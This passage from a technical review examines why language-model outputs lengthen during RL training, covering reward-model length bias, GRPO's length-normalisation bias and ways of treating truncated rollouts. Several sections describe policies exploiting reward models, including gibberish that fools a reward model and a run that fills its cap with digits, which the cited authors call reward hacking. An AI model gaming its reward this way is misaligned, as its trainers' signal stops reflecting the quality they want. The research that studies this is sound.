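The last row comes from comparing outputs of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide, measured the change in average score within each bin, and averaged these changes, giving more weight to bins with more outputs. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, both before and after training, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average score rises by 0.6, but the score within each bin stays the same, so the whole gain counts as an effect of length. On WebGPT the average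 score rose by 0.82, while the weighted average of the changes within bins was only 0.02.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because the outputs had grown so much that few bins held examples from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the KL coefficient tripled, which held the mean length on WebGPT to 120 tokens and gave more overlap. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

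The method also attributes to length the effects of anything else that changes with it. If an answer adds a missing fact and moves into a longer bin, for example, the resulting gain in reward counts as a gain from length. The figures therefore measure how closely reward followed length, but not how much of the added text was padding.

Two other experiments help separate the effect of the reward model from that of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to recognise harmless answers, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because a brief refusal is often the safest reply. PPO on this reward did not lengthen the outputs. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Outputs still grew, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. PPO therefore does not always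 lengthen outputs, and they can grow without it, although some training losses do lengthen outputs by themselves.

### Rewarding length alone, and penalising it

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward models and trained on length alone. Their new reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a target length L and falls off evenly on either side. They set L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They compared each policy with the model it started from using AlpacaFarm, which prompts commercial language models to imitate human raters.

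The policies trained with length as the reward won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Those trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. These judges detected almost no benefit from the learned rewards beyond that of rewarding token count.

To check whether the simulated judges simply preferred longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training had changed more than length. They argue that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, because the starting model would rarely write it, and so pushes the policy towards fuller descriptions. Runs without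 the penalty fit this explanation. On RLCD, removing it raised the mean length from 98 tokens to 163 and cut the win rate from 64% to 51%.

Attempts to hold length down during PPO went badly. One method subtracted one standard deviation of the reward for every N additional tokens, where N was roughly the starting mean length. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward then did not rise during training. On RLCD, the penalty cut the mean length from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the result to the ordinary PPO policy only 44% of the time. Another method replaced every output more than 24 tokens above N with a random one from the same batch. Training failed to converge on Stack and RLCD. On WebGPT, the mean settled at 127 tokens, just above the threshold of 124, and the judges rated the answers about as highly as those of the ordinary run.

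The WebGPT reward may plausibly have contained nothing to learn except length. That explanation is not plausible for Stack, where both methods failed even though a later run with a different reward model improved the answers while making them shorter. A penalty that cancels most of the variation in a reward can also leave too weak a signal for PPO to learn from, whatever else the reward measures. Singhal and colleagues found that stricter versions of the constraints generally made convergence worse.

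### Whether the cap redirected training on Stack

The cap's effect was most visible on Stack, where outputs averaged 203 tokens before training and 257 afterwards. The cap was 256, so practically every answer must have run to the limit. Stack is also the dataset where most of the reward gain came from something other than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the outputs started so close to the limit that lengthening them could add little reward, and that technical questions may depend more on other features.

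The cap could have raised the within-bin share of the reward gain on Stack in two ways. It may have led training to improve the answers more, in which case a low cap would partly repair a biased reward, or it may only have reduced the gain from length. The reward on Stack rose by 0.89, of which 0.48 came from within bins and 0.41 from length. With the same within-bin gain, length would have had to contribute about 1.3 for the share to fall to RLCD's 27%, which a higher cap might have allowed. For the share to fall to WebGPT's 2%, length would have had to contribute more than 20, which is not credible. The cap's effect on the gain from length therefore can't be the only difference between Stack and WebGPT.

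Redirection by the cap is an unlikely explanation, because training on WebGPT also had a cap. WebGPT outputs started at 100 tokens with a limit of 156, which left 56 tokens of room, compared with 53 on Stack. The trained WebGPT policy averaged 230 tokens when the evaluation allowed 256, so it had very probably been hitting the lower limit throughout the later part of training. Yet its answers hardly improved within bins. The cap had only hidden the pressure towards length, and outputs grew longer once the limit was raised.

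The differences between the datasets offer a better explanation. Stack's reward model had the weakest correlation with length of the three. Singhal and colleagues also retrained the reward models on balanced data, dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the balanced model agreed with the human judges only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On Stack, it still agreed with 61.9% of the recorded preferences, and its correlation with length fell to −0.09. A policy trained on the balanced Stack model wrote 148 tokens on average, and the simulated judges preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. The Stack comparisons thus contained a learnable signal other than length, and a policy could be trained on it while its answers stayed far below the cap. None of the runs changed the cap while keeping the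 dataset the same, so some redirection remains possible, but these results give little reason to think it happened.

It is easier to show that the cap also made output length useless as a measurement on Stack. Singhal and colleagues tried rescaling the reward, raising the KL coefficient, adding mismatched question-and-answer pairs to the reward model's data, and removing the pairs that were easiest for the model. On WebGPT, these changes reduced the mean length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 141. On Stack, the same changes left it between 244 and 256. Even if one of them had halved the reward for length there, the outputs could still have run to the limit, and their length would not have shown the change.

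### Taking length out of the reward

Balancing the data is the most direct remedy, but it doesn't always work. On RLCD the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 after balancing. The other features that distinguish helpful from unhelpful dialogue may correlate with length even when the pairs are balanced.

Zhao and colleagues correct the length bias in the reward model itself. A small network first learns to predict the reward model's scores from length. The reward model then trains on the preference data with an added term that discourages correlation between its scores and that prediction. The two alternate, training for eight steps each, so the network can keep up as the bias changes. Because the network can fit a curve, the correction can be strong for short answers and weak for long ones, where a fixed deduction per token would be too large.

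Zhao and colleagues tested the corrected reward model by using it to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers and training policies on the new labels with DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, mean length was 174 tokens, compared with 254 for the uncorrected reward model and 227 for a fixed deduction per token. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for the uncorrected reward model and 57.7% for the fixed deduction. A Gemma2 model showed a similar but smaller gain. In these tests, the reward model only chose between existing answers. They did not test the correction in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new outputs and can find whatever bias the correction missed.

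In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning without changing the reward model. They trained Qwen3 models for 400 steps on real users' prompts. With ordinary GRPO, the mean length of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult requests, doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With their method, GR³, it stayed at 1,178. The benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6 with GRPO and to 92.8 with GR³.

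GR³ multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + α · length/mean length), where the mean is taken over the group of answers to the same prompt and α sets the strength. The more common approach is to subtract a penalty. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, a useful answer of 2,000 tokens with a reward of 0.9 scores −0.1, while an empty reply with a reward of 0 scores 0, so the policy does better by writing nothing. Under multiplication, an answer with a reward of 0 scores 0 at any length, and shortening an answer raises its score only in proportion to its reward. In Li and colleagues' comparison, subtracted penalties of every strength they tried led to a rapid drop in length and a loss of reward, the start of a collapse to the minimum length.

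Li and colleagues chose the largest α at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length would almost never get a negative advantage. For chat this was 0.00133, which is so small that an answer twice the average length loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. So small a penalty probably suffices because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The reward model's score passes through a function that levels off near 1, so once the policy reliably beats the reference answer, the rewards in a group become nearly equal. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation then turns small differences into advantages of the usual size. By the same reasoning, a very slight bias in the reward model would be enough to drive the growth in length under ordinary GRPO. The course of training with GR³ fits this account, since length rose at first and came down once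 performance had levelled off.

Neither policy's average answer length came near the caps of 4,096 tokens in training and 8,192 at evaluation. GR³ therefore kept answers short while leaving ample room for longer ones, and no cap had done both in the earlier runs on WebGPT.

The same rescaling works without a reward model. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a correctness reward, GRPO lengthened its answers to MATH500 from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 and left accuracy at 92.1%. GR³ shortened them to 1,764 tokens and raised accuracy to 94.0%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, both methods shortened the answers from a mean of 13,213 tokens, GRPO to 11,079 and GR³ to 7,923.

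A correction fitted to ordinary answers might not hold for the text that a policy finds. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, optimised meaningless text against the same reward model that Li and colleagues used. The text's average score stayed below that of good reference answers up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 at 2,048 tokens, the cap on generation. The optimisation had scored complete outputs, so it may have found patterns that work at the full length, in which case the cap helped determine where the jump occurred. A curve fitted to the shorter versions would not have predicted the jump.

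### Rewards from rubrics

Some trainers now use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks each output against. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the output meets. Longer outputs can still earn more, because each additional point they make may satisfy another criterion.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used such a reward, alongside one for correct answers, to train a model to reason about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the criteria and checked whether the outputs met them. At each step it compared the policy's rollouts and proposed new criteria, and the system dropped any that all the rollouts met or all of them failed, since these couldn't affect the advantages. Under a fixed rubric, adding length should eventually stop increasing the reward,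 because an answer that already meets every criterion can't score higher. Replacing the criteria that the policy already meets restores the incentive to write more, so evolving rubrics may keep lengthening outputs after fixed ones would have stopped.

Yu and colleagues recognised that the rubric gave higher scores to longer reasoning and added a term that decreases linearly with length. At a weight of 0.05, the reasoning still ran too long. At 0.20, it became too compressed, and accuracy fell on all three of their benchmarks. They settled on 0.15 and report that length then stabilised. Subtracting a penalty therefore doesn't always lead to collapse, although the same kind of penalty failed for Li and colleagues. Here the reward for correct answers counteracted the pressure to shorten the reasoning, but the workable range of weights was still narrow.

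The excess length did little measurable harm to accuracy. On MMAU, a benchmark with 1,000 questions about audio, the model scored 77.2% without the length term and 78.0% with it, a difference of eight questions. On the other two benchmarks, it also scored about one point higher with the length term. The main drawback of the longer reasoning was probably the computation it used.

### Whether the longer answers are better

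People may prefer longer answers because they contain more, in which case a reward model that favours length has learned something true about quality. The within-bin method can't settle this because it measures what the reward model rewarded, not the quality of the text. Plain win rates can't settle it either, because the language models used as judges may share the bias.

Length-controlled win rates are more informative. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judges answers to everyday requests, and the length-controlled win rate estimates how often it would prefer a policy's answers if both sides were equally long. Under ordinary GRPO, the answers of Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model grew from 737 tokens to 1,993 on this benchmark, and its length-controlled score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which they scored without length control, the same policy's score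 rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Training made the answers more attractive to a judge, but not by enough to justify their length.

The larger model's length-controlled score rose from 50.2 to 53.5 as its answers grew from 778 tokens to 1,670, so the longer answers were better even after the adjustment for length. But GR³ reached 55.8 with 765 tokens. If another policy does at least as well with half the text, the additional text wasn't needed. This kind of comparison is the most convincing answer to the objection because it doesn't require anyone to decide how to weigh length against quality.

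Singhal and colleagues' balanced run on Stack provides less clear evidence of the same kind. Its 148-token answers beat answers of 257 tokens, but nearly all the longer answers had hit the cap, and two of the three examples printed in the paper break off mid-sentence. The judges may have marked the longer answers down for being unfinished rather than too long.

None of these studies asked people to judge the trained policies' answers, and Zhao and colleagues concede that people often prefer detail, especially when they have asked for it. A reward with no correlation to length could therefore undervalue detail that people want. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the correction lowered the Qwen reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. Over all pairs, accuracy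 fell from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and rose from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma. If length had been a dependable sign of what people valued in these dialogues, removing its influence should have lowered overall accuracy far more.

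## Ablations of how training treats long and cut-off outputs

Outputs often grow even when the reward comes from a program that checks only the final answer, not from a reward model that favours longer text. Some of the growth can come from the formula that turns rewards into updates, and some from how trainers treat rollouts that the cap cuts off. Researchers have studied both through ablations, which change one part of the training procedure and keep the rest the same.

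### Dividing by length

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. It averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group, so a token's weight in the update is the rollout's advantage divided by the rollout's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this creates a length bias. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, as in the earlier group of four, and is 500 tokens long, each token gets −0.58/500, or −0.00116. If it is 4,000 tokens long, each token gets −0.000145, an eighth of the penalty.

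A simplified policy shows how this lengthens outputs. Suppose its chance of stopping is the same at every token and its wrong answers are either 500 or 4,000 tokens long, with a mean of 2,250. Penalising an answer makes its one choice to stop less likely, but also its hundreds or thousands of choices to continue. For an answer with L tokens and advantage A, the net push on the chance of stopping (strictly, on its log-odds) is A(1 − L/2,250). With A = −0.58, penalising the 500-token answer makes stopping less likely, with a push of 0.58 × 0.78, and penalising the 4,000-token answer makes stopping more likely by the same amount. The two pushes cancel, so the average length stays the same. But GRPO divides each push by the answer's length, which makes the push towards longer outputs eight times as strong as the push towards shorter ones.

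The same happens with any spread of lengths, because the average of 1/L is always larger than 1 divided by the average of L. Right answers have a positive advantage, which reverses the effect, so dividing by length shortens them. A group's advantages add up to zero, so the two effects would cancel if right and wrong answers had the same lengths and the same chance of stopping. The bias can lengthen wrong answers only if something in the text, such as signs of confusion, lets the policy stop later when it is failing. Right answers can also shrink only so far before they become wrong, while wrong answers can grow until they reach the cap.

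A truncated rollout with zero reward counts as a wrong answer of the maximum length. GRPO's formula therefore gives it the smallest per-token penalty of any wrong answer in the group, so training corrects the pile-up at the cap most weakly.

### Testing the correction

Liu, Chen and colleagues call their corrected version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the cap, instead of each rollout's length, so tokens in short and long wrong answers get the same penalty. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the policy almost always or almost never solves.

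Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two formulas by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both formulas, length and reward rose together at first. Under GRPO, outputs kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Wrong answers on test problems were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. The reward was identical in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from dividing by length. Outputs still grew somewhat under Dr. GRPO, so GRPO's formula accounts for only part of the usual growth.

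*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Wrong answers from a small Qwen3 base model trained with GRPO's averaging tended to be longer than right ones. Some of that gap is probably because hard problems take more text and lead to more mistakes.

The bias affects PPO code as well as GRPO. The published PPO formula does not divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and dividing by it changes nothing. Researchers who reported growing outputs under PPO may therefore have unknowingly used a biased formula.

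Removing the bias makes Dr. GRPO's updates vary more from one sample to the next, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

### Length biases in other formulas

Dividing by output length can also make outputs too short. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model lists the objects in crowded images, so each object it lists makes the output longer. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, and the division gave their tokens larger updates. Training therefore pushed the policy towards listing fewer objects. A constant divisor removes this effect.

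Many trainers use token averaging instead, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group or batch, so tokens in long and short rollouts count equally. He and colleagues adopted it to reduce length bias. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* adopted it because it gives more weight to long rollouts, on the view that learning to write at length matters more for reasoning.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, showed that token averaging ties the influence of right and wrong answers to their lengths. If a group has one right answer of 500 tokens and one wrong answer of 4,000, with advantages of +1 and −1, the wrong answer gets eight times the total weight of the right one. By Liu, Chen and colleagues' standard this is not an error, since Dr. GRPO and the exact gradient of expected reward also give a long rollout more total influence. The problem is unstable training. When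 Huang and colleagues trained two models on two datasets each, token averaging ended with accuracy 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points lower than GRPO's averaging in three of the four settings.

Their alternative averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights each average by its number of rollouts. It had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, likewise found that the better choice depends on the model. Token averaging worked better for base models, and GRPO's averaging worked better for models already trained to follow instructions.

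Practical advice still conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, attributes the growing length of wrong answers to token averaging and recommends averaging within each rollout first. It argues that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens, but this happens under the averaging it recommends. Under token averaging, the penalty per token doesn't depend on the rollout's length. Following the guide to stop wrong answers from growing would therefore introduce the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues identified.

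Another algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), has a bias that can shorten outputs until they collapse. Trainers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so they weight each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability when it was sampled. GRPO calculates this ratio for each token, while GSPO calculates it for the whole rollout and raises it to the power 1/L, where L is the rollout's length. Differentiating that power produces a factor of 1/L, which brings back GRPO's division by length.

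*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains why GSPO's result differs from GRPO's. Both algorithms ignore updates once the ratio has moved too far, a step called clipping. GSPO clips whole rollouts, and the usual settings let the ratio rise further than it can fall, so training discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and for them the division favours short outputs. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a model to reason about images with each algorithm under otherwise identical settings. Outputs grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO.

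Their correction multiplies each rollout's term by its length. On validation problems, it raised the mean length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose from 37.3% to 41.3% for the smaller model, and from 68.0% to 80.0% for the larger one on two years of AIME problems, so the extra tokens were evidently useful. The task also affected the outcome, since the collapse on image problems did not occur when the training data included a set of harder mathematics problems.

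### A small run that stopped learning at the cap

Outputs can pile up at a cap even when the reward favours short ones. Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the summary's distance from 20 characters, so a summary of exactly that length scored 0. Within the first hundredth of a pass through the data, the model was filling all 256 tokens allowed by the cap with random numbers.

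Qwen models write each digit as a separate token, so 256 tokens of digits make 256 characters and score −236. All eight rollouts in a group then had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the policy learned nothing more from the reward. Only the KL penalty still affected the updates, and with a coefficient of 0.001 it did not restore the summaries.

One shorter rollout could have restarted learning. If seven rollouts score −236 and an eighth stops at 250 characters and scores −230, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, although it is still 230 characters too long. But the policy had apparently stopped producing rollouts of different lengths.

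This was a single informal run, and it does not establish why the outputs grew. The reward gave outputs at the cap a very low score, so the policy was not exploiting it, although Mukherjee calls the failure reward hacking. The earlier argument that a pile-up implies a positive marginal reward does not apply here, because it assumed that training follows the reward, and in this run training did not. A flat reward curve with no variation in reward within groups would distinguish this failure from a policy that gains by writing more.

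### Which rollouts send a gradient

Suppose a policy attempts a problem eight times. Two rollouts finish with the right answer, three finish with wrong answers, and the cap truncates the other three. Right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. If truncated rollouts also earn 0, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43. If the trainer instead masks the truncated rollouts and leaves them out of the mean, the remaining five have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

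| Treatment of the truncated rollouts | Each right answer (2) | Each wrong answer (3) | Each truncated rollout (3) | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Masked, left out of the mean | +1.22 | −0.82 | no gradient | 0 |
| Masked, counted in the mean as zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | no gradient | +1.73 |

Under a zero reward, all eight rollouts contribute to the gradient that updates the policy. Penalizing the truncated ones pushes the policy towards finishing, because they contain thousands of choices to continue and none to stop. The strength of this push depends on how the loss is averaged. If wrong answers have 4,000 tokens each and the cap is 8,000, truncated rollouts receive half of the total penalty under GRPO's averaging and two thirds under token averaging.

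Under masking, only the five finished rollouts contribute to the gradient. A masked rollout affects the policy as if it had an advantage of zero, the same as an average rollout. Training therefore favors hitting the cap over finishing with a wrong answer.

The two forms of masking differ in whether they indirectly push the policy to stop before the cap. When the truncated rollouts still count in the mean, the advantages of the finished ones add up to +1.73, so the update reinforces whatever the finished rollouts have in common, including stopping before the cap. When the truncated rollouts don't count, the advantages add up to zero and this indirect pressure disappears.

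On an easier problem, the policy might give five right answers and no wrong ones, with three rollouts truncated. If the truncated rollouts get zero reward, each right answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each truncated rollout has −1.29, which strongly pushes the policy to finish. If the trainer instead leaves the truncated rollouts out of the mean, the remaining rewards are all equal, so there is no gradient and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

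A negative reward for truncation can reinforce wrong answers on problems the policy cannot solve. If five rollouts finish with wrong answers and earn 0, while three are truncated and earn −1, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.77 for finishing. *DAPO* avoids this by discarding groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

He and colleagues explain the difference between a zero reward and masking by writing expected reward as the share of rollouts that finish, multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. In the group of eight, this is 5/8 × 2/5, or 25%. Giving truncated rollouts a zero reward trains the policy on the whole product, while masking them and leaving them out of the mean trains it only on the accuracy of finished rollouts. If one wrong answer became a truncated rollout, that accuracy would rise from 40% to 50%, even though the policy would still solve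 the problem only twice in eight attempts.

### DAPO's two rules

*DAPO*'s developers argue that its default penalty for truncated rollouts punishes sound reasoning for length alone and makes the training signal noisy. They first tried masking, then designed a gradual penalty, which they call soft overlong punishment. For an output of |y| tokens, they add this amount to the reward for correctness:

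- 0, if |y| is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − |y|)/4,096, if |y| is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if |y| is above 20,480

An output of 18,432 tokens gets a length penalty of (16,384 − 18,432)/4,096, or −0.5. With *DAPO*'s correctness rewards of 1 and −1, a right answer of that length scores 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. A right answer that finishes at exactly 20,480 tokens scores 0, which is more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

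Within the last 4,096 tokens, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.24 for every 1,000 extra tokens. Changing a wrong answer to a right one raises it by 2, so 1,000 extra tokens raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of being right by more than 12 percentage points. If extra tokens help, but by less than that, expected reward is highest at 16,384 tokens, where the penalty begins. Rollouts could then pile up there, and someone checking only the truncation rate would wrongly conclude that the pile-up had gone.

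*DAPO* reports the AIME 2024 score after adding each of several techniques in turn. Masking raised the score from 30 to 36, a change to the clipping raised it to 38, the soft penalty to 41, and token averaging to 42. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* puts the standard deviation of such a score at 1.2 points when the model attempts each problem 32 times, as in *DAPO*. The gain from masking is well above that, the gain from the soft penalty less clearly so, and the gain from token averaging could be chance. The standard deviation doesn't account for differences between training runs.

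Most of the *DAPO* experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because it was "somehow overlapping" with the soft penalty, according to the documentation of verl, the software *DAPO* runs on. The practitioner kalomaze points this out in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*. The list, however, gives the impression that the final system, which scored 50, used both rules.

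### Four ablations of masking

Four sets of experiments compare masking truncated rollouts with giving them a zero or negative reward. Three use mathematics problems and come from *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, from He and colleagues, and from Liu, Liu and colleagues. The fourth, from Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trains models to write code.

| Source | Caps tested | Effect of masking on length | Effect of masking on accuracy |
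|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 8K | Truncation fell more slowly, or rose | None when tested at 32K |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | 8K, 16K, 24K, 32K | Less concise outputs at 32K | Clear gain at 8K, smaller at 16K, none at 24K, loss at 32K |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 8K, 16K, 20K | Shorter at 8K, longer at 20K | Clear gain at 8K, little at 20K |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | 8K | Faster growth, ending nearer the cap | Early peak, then decline, if every truncated rollout is masked |

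The runs by He and colleagues match the group of eight most directly. They started from a model whose outputs were already long and tested both forms of masking. When truncated rollouts received zero reward, truncation fell quickly. When they were masked and left out of the mean, truncation rose steadily. Accuracy rose among the rollouts that finished but fell over all rollouts, as the product formula predicts when training ignores the share that finishes. He and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking. Masking truncated rollouts but keeping them in the mean gave a result between those of the other two treatments, as expected if it leaves some indirect pressure to finish.

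The zero reward did not seem to damage the policy's reasoning. When He and colleagues tested the policies at 32K tokens, a limit that rarely truncates an answer, all three treatments gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024. The run that produced their released mathematics model also used a zero reward. Its first stage, capped at 8K tokens, cut the mean length at the 32K test limit from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy, so much of the text that the 8K cap had been cutting off was unnecessary.

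*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a different result for the 8K stage. About 30% of its rollouts exceeded the cap at the start, and masking them gave a clear improvement. The paper argues that a low cap cuts off much sound reasoning, and that this source of noise shrinks as the cap rises. At 32K, the run that penalised truncation scored 71.4% on AIME 2024, and the run that masked it scored 70.2%. On the newer of two sets of programming problems, they scored 48.0% and 45.1% respectively. The difference on AIME is small, but the penalised model stayed ahead on every test even when both could write up to 64K tokens, so its lead does not depend on the 32K limit.

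*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used harder problems as well as higher caps in the later stages, and it started each stage from the model trained with masking in the previous one. By the 32K stage, the model had already learned to work under lower caps. The experiments support masking early and penalising later in this sequence, but they do not show what would happen to an untrained policy that started at 32K.

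The two sets of results differ at 8K, and neither the starting share of truncated rollouts nor the size of the models (7 billion parameters in both cases) obviously explains why. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* began from a stronger model and used different data. Its comparison also gave truncated rollouts a negative reward, while He and colleagues gave them zero. If wrong answers receive the same reward as truncated ones, this difference disappears once GRPO normalises rewards within the group. If truncated rollouts receive less than wrong answers, training pushes the model harder to finish, but it also penalises sound reasoning more heavily when it is cut off.

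### Why masking sometimes shortens outputs

Liu, Liu and colleagues found shorter outputs with masking at 8K, which is surprising if masking removes pressure to finish. A possible explanation is that only finished rollouts contribute gradients under masking, so the effect on length depends on whether their right answers are shorter or longer than their wrong ones. If the right answers are shorter, reinforcing them shortens the policy's outputs, even with no penalty for reaching the cap. Outputs grow if longer answers are more often right, or if failing rollouts can avoid a penalty by running past the cap. Masking could therefore have opposite effects in different experiments, though Liu, Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

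They also found that many rollouts truncated at 8K were long but still making progress, while those truncated at 20K were more often repetitive or unable to stop. Masking therefore mostly protects unfinished work at 8K, but at 20K it mostly exempts loops from any penalty. This change fits the falling benefit of masking in both their results and those of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*.

Liu, Liu and colleagues report that when models that had already learned to follow instructions were trained without masking, a growing share of their truncated rollouts were repetitive. With masking, that share fell and stayed low. They infer that masking helps the policy learn when to stop.

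The share of truncated rollouts that are repetitive can't establish this alone. Suppose 100 rollouts are truncated and 20 of them are repetitive. If penalties teach most of the others to finish, 40 truncated rollouts might remain, 16 of them repetitive. The share would have doubled from 20% to 40% while the number of repetitive rollouts fell. Masking could keep the share low by letting more unfinished but orderly rollouts continue to hit the cap. Counting repetitive rollouts among all rollouts would resolve the question.

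Li, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on programming problems and varied the share of truncated rollouts they masked. Their results are the clearest evidence that masking can cause a pile-up. The more truncated rollouts they masked, the faster outputs grew and the closer to the cap their lengths settled. Masking 30% of them made outputs grow about as fast as masking all of them, so the effect of removing the penalty on truncated rollouts is evidently not proportional to the share masked. The experiments don't explain why.

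Some of the added length was useful. Li, Huang and colleagues' full method combines partial masking with a different way of setting how random the sampling is. With a cap of 4K tokens in training and testing, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 23.3% on recent programming problems, compared with 20.4% for *DAPO*. Raising the cap to 8K at test time increased the full method's score slightly, to 24.0%, and left *DAPO*'s unchanged. Because the full method includes both changes, masking may not account for all of the improvement.

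### Removing pressure or removing noise

kalomaze objects to masking on principle. A policy learns to avoid an outcome only if that outcome lowers its reward, and masking removes the outcome from the update instead. In kalomaze's words, masking "is the absence of pressure". Users of the finished model have no such mask: if it runs out of room, they get an unfinished answer. Training only on rollouts that finish therefore improves performance on a selected set of attempts, while users meet all of them.

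The post adds that masking and the soft penalty are not interchangeable. The soft penalty gives a long correct answer less reward than a short one, so it acts before the cap and directly favours finishing early. Masking shortens outputs only when shorter rollouts happen to score better among those that finished. kalomaze also criticises implementations that count truncated rollouts in the mean and then mask them, because the finished rollouts' advantages are then computed against attempts that the update ignores. This produces the surplus of +1.73 in the group of eight. It distorts the advantages, but in He and colleagues' runs it seems to have left more pressure to finish than masking that also leaves truncated rollouts out of the mean.

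kalomaze cites Open-R1, an open project to reproduce a reasoning model, as a warning about masking. Its developers considered masking essential for stability, but found that rewards rose while results on separate tests got worse. kalomaze suspects that masking removed too many hard problems, which tend to need long reasoning. The developers attributed the decline to small batches and reported that larger ones prevented it. kalomaze doubts that the published curves support this, but concedes that too many things varied to prove that masking caused the decline. The controlled comparison by He et al. is much better evidence for the objection to masking.

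*DAPO* and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reply that penalising every truncated rollout misleads the policy. Suppose two of the three truncated rollouts in the group of eight would have reached the right answer with another 1,000 tokens. A zero reward gives their reasoning the same negative advantage as a mistake, and the policy may become less likely to reason that way on problems where it would have had enough tokens to finish.

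Whether this penalty counts as noise depends on the cap users will face. If the finished model will have the same cap, an unfinished answer is worth nothing to them, and the penalty is accurate. If trainers plan to raise the cap later, the penalty is wrong about any rollout that would have succeeded with more tokens. The 8K stages were temporary, so the argument about noise applies to them. Yet He and colleagues found that penalising truncation did not reduce accuracy at 32K, so the noise does not always do lasting harm.

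Li, Huang and colleagues mask a truncated rollout only if it has not produced a wrong answer, its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them (a check for loops), and a random draw selects it. Other truncated rollouts still receive a penalty. Training was more stable and ended with higher accuracy than with no masking or full masking.

However, the check for repetition detects an exact loop only if the loop's length divides evenly into 128. It would catch a 64-token phrase repeated to the cap but miss a 100-token one, so the mask could protect some of the rollouts that are most important to penalise. The compression test used in the on-policy distillation experiments would catch both.

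## Experiments that raise or lower the cap

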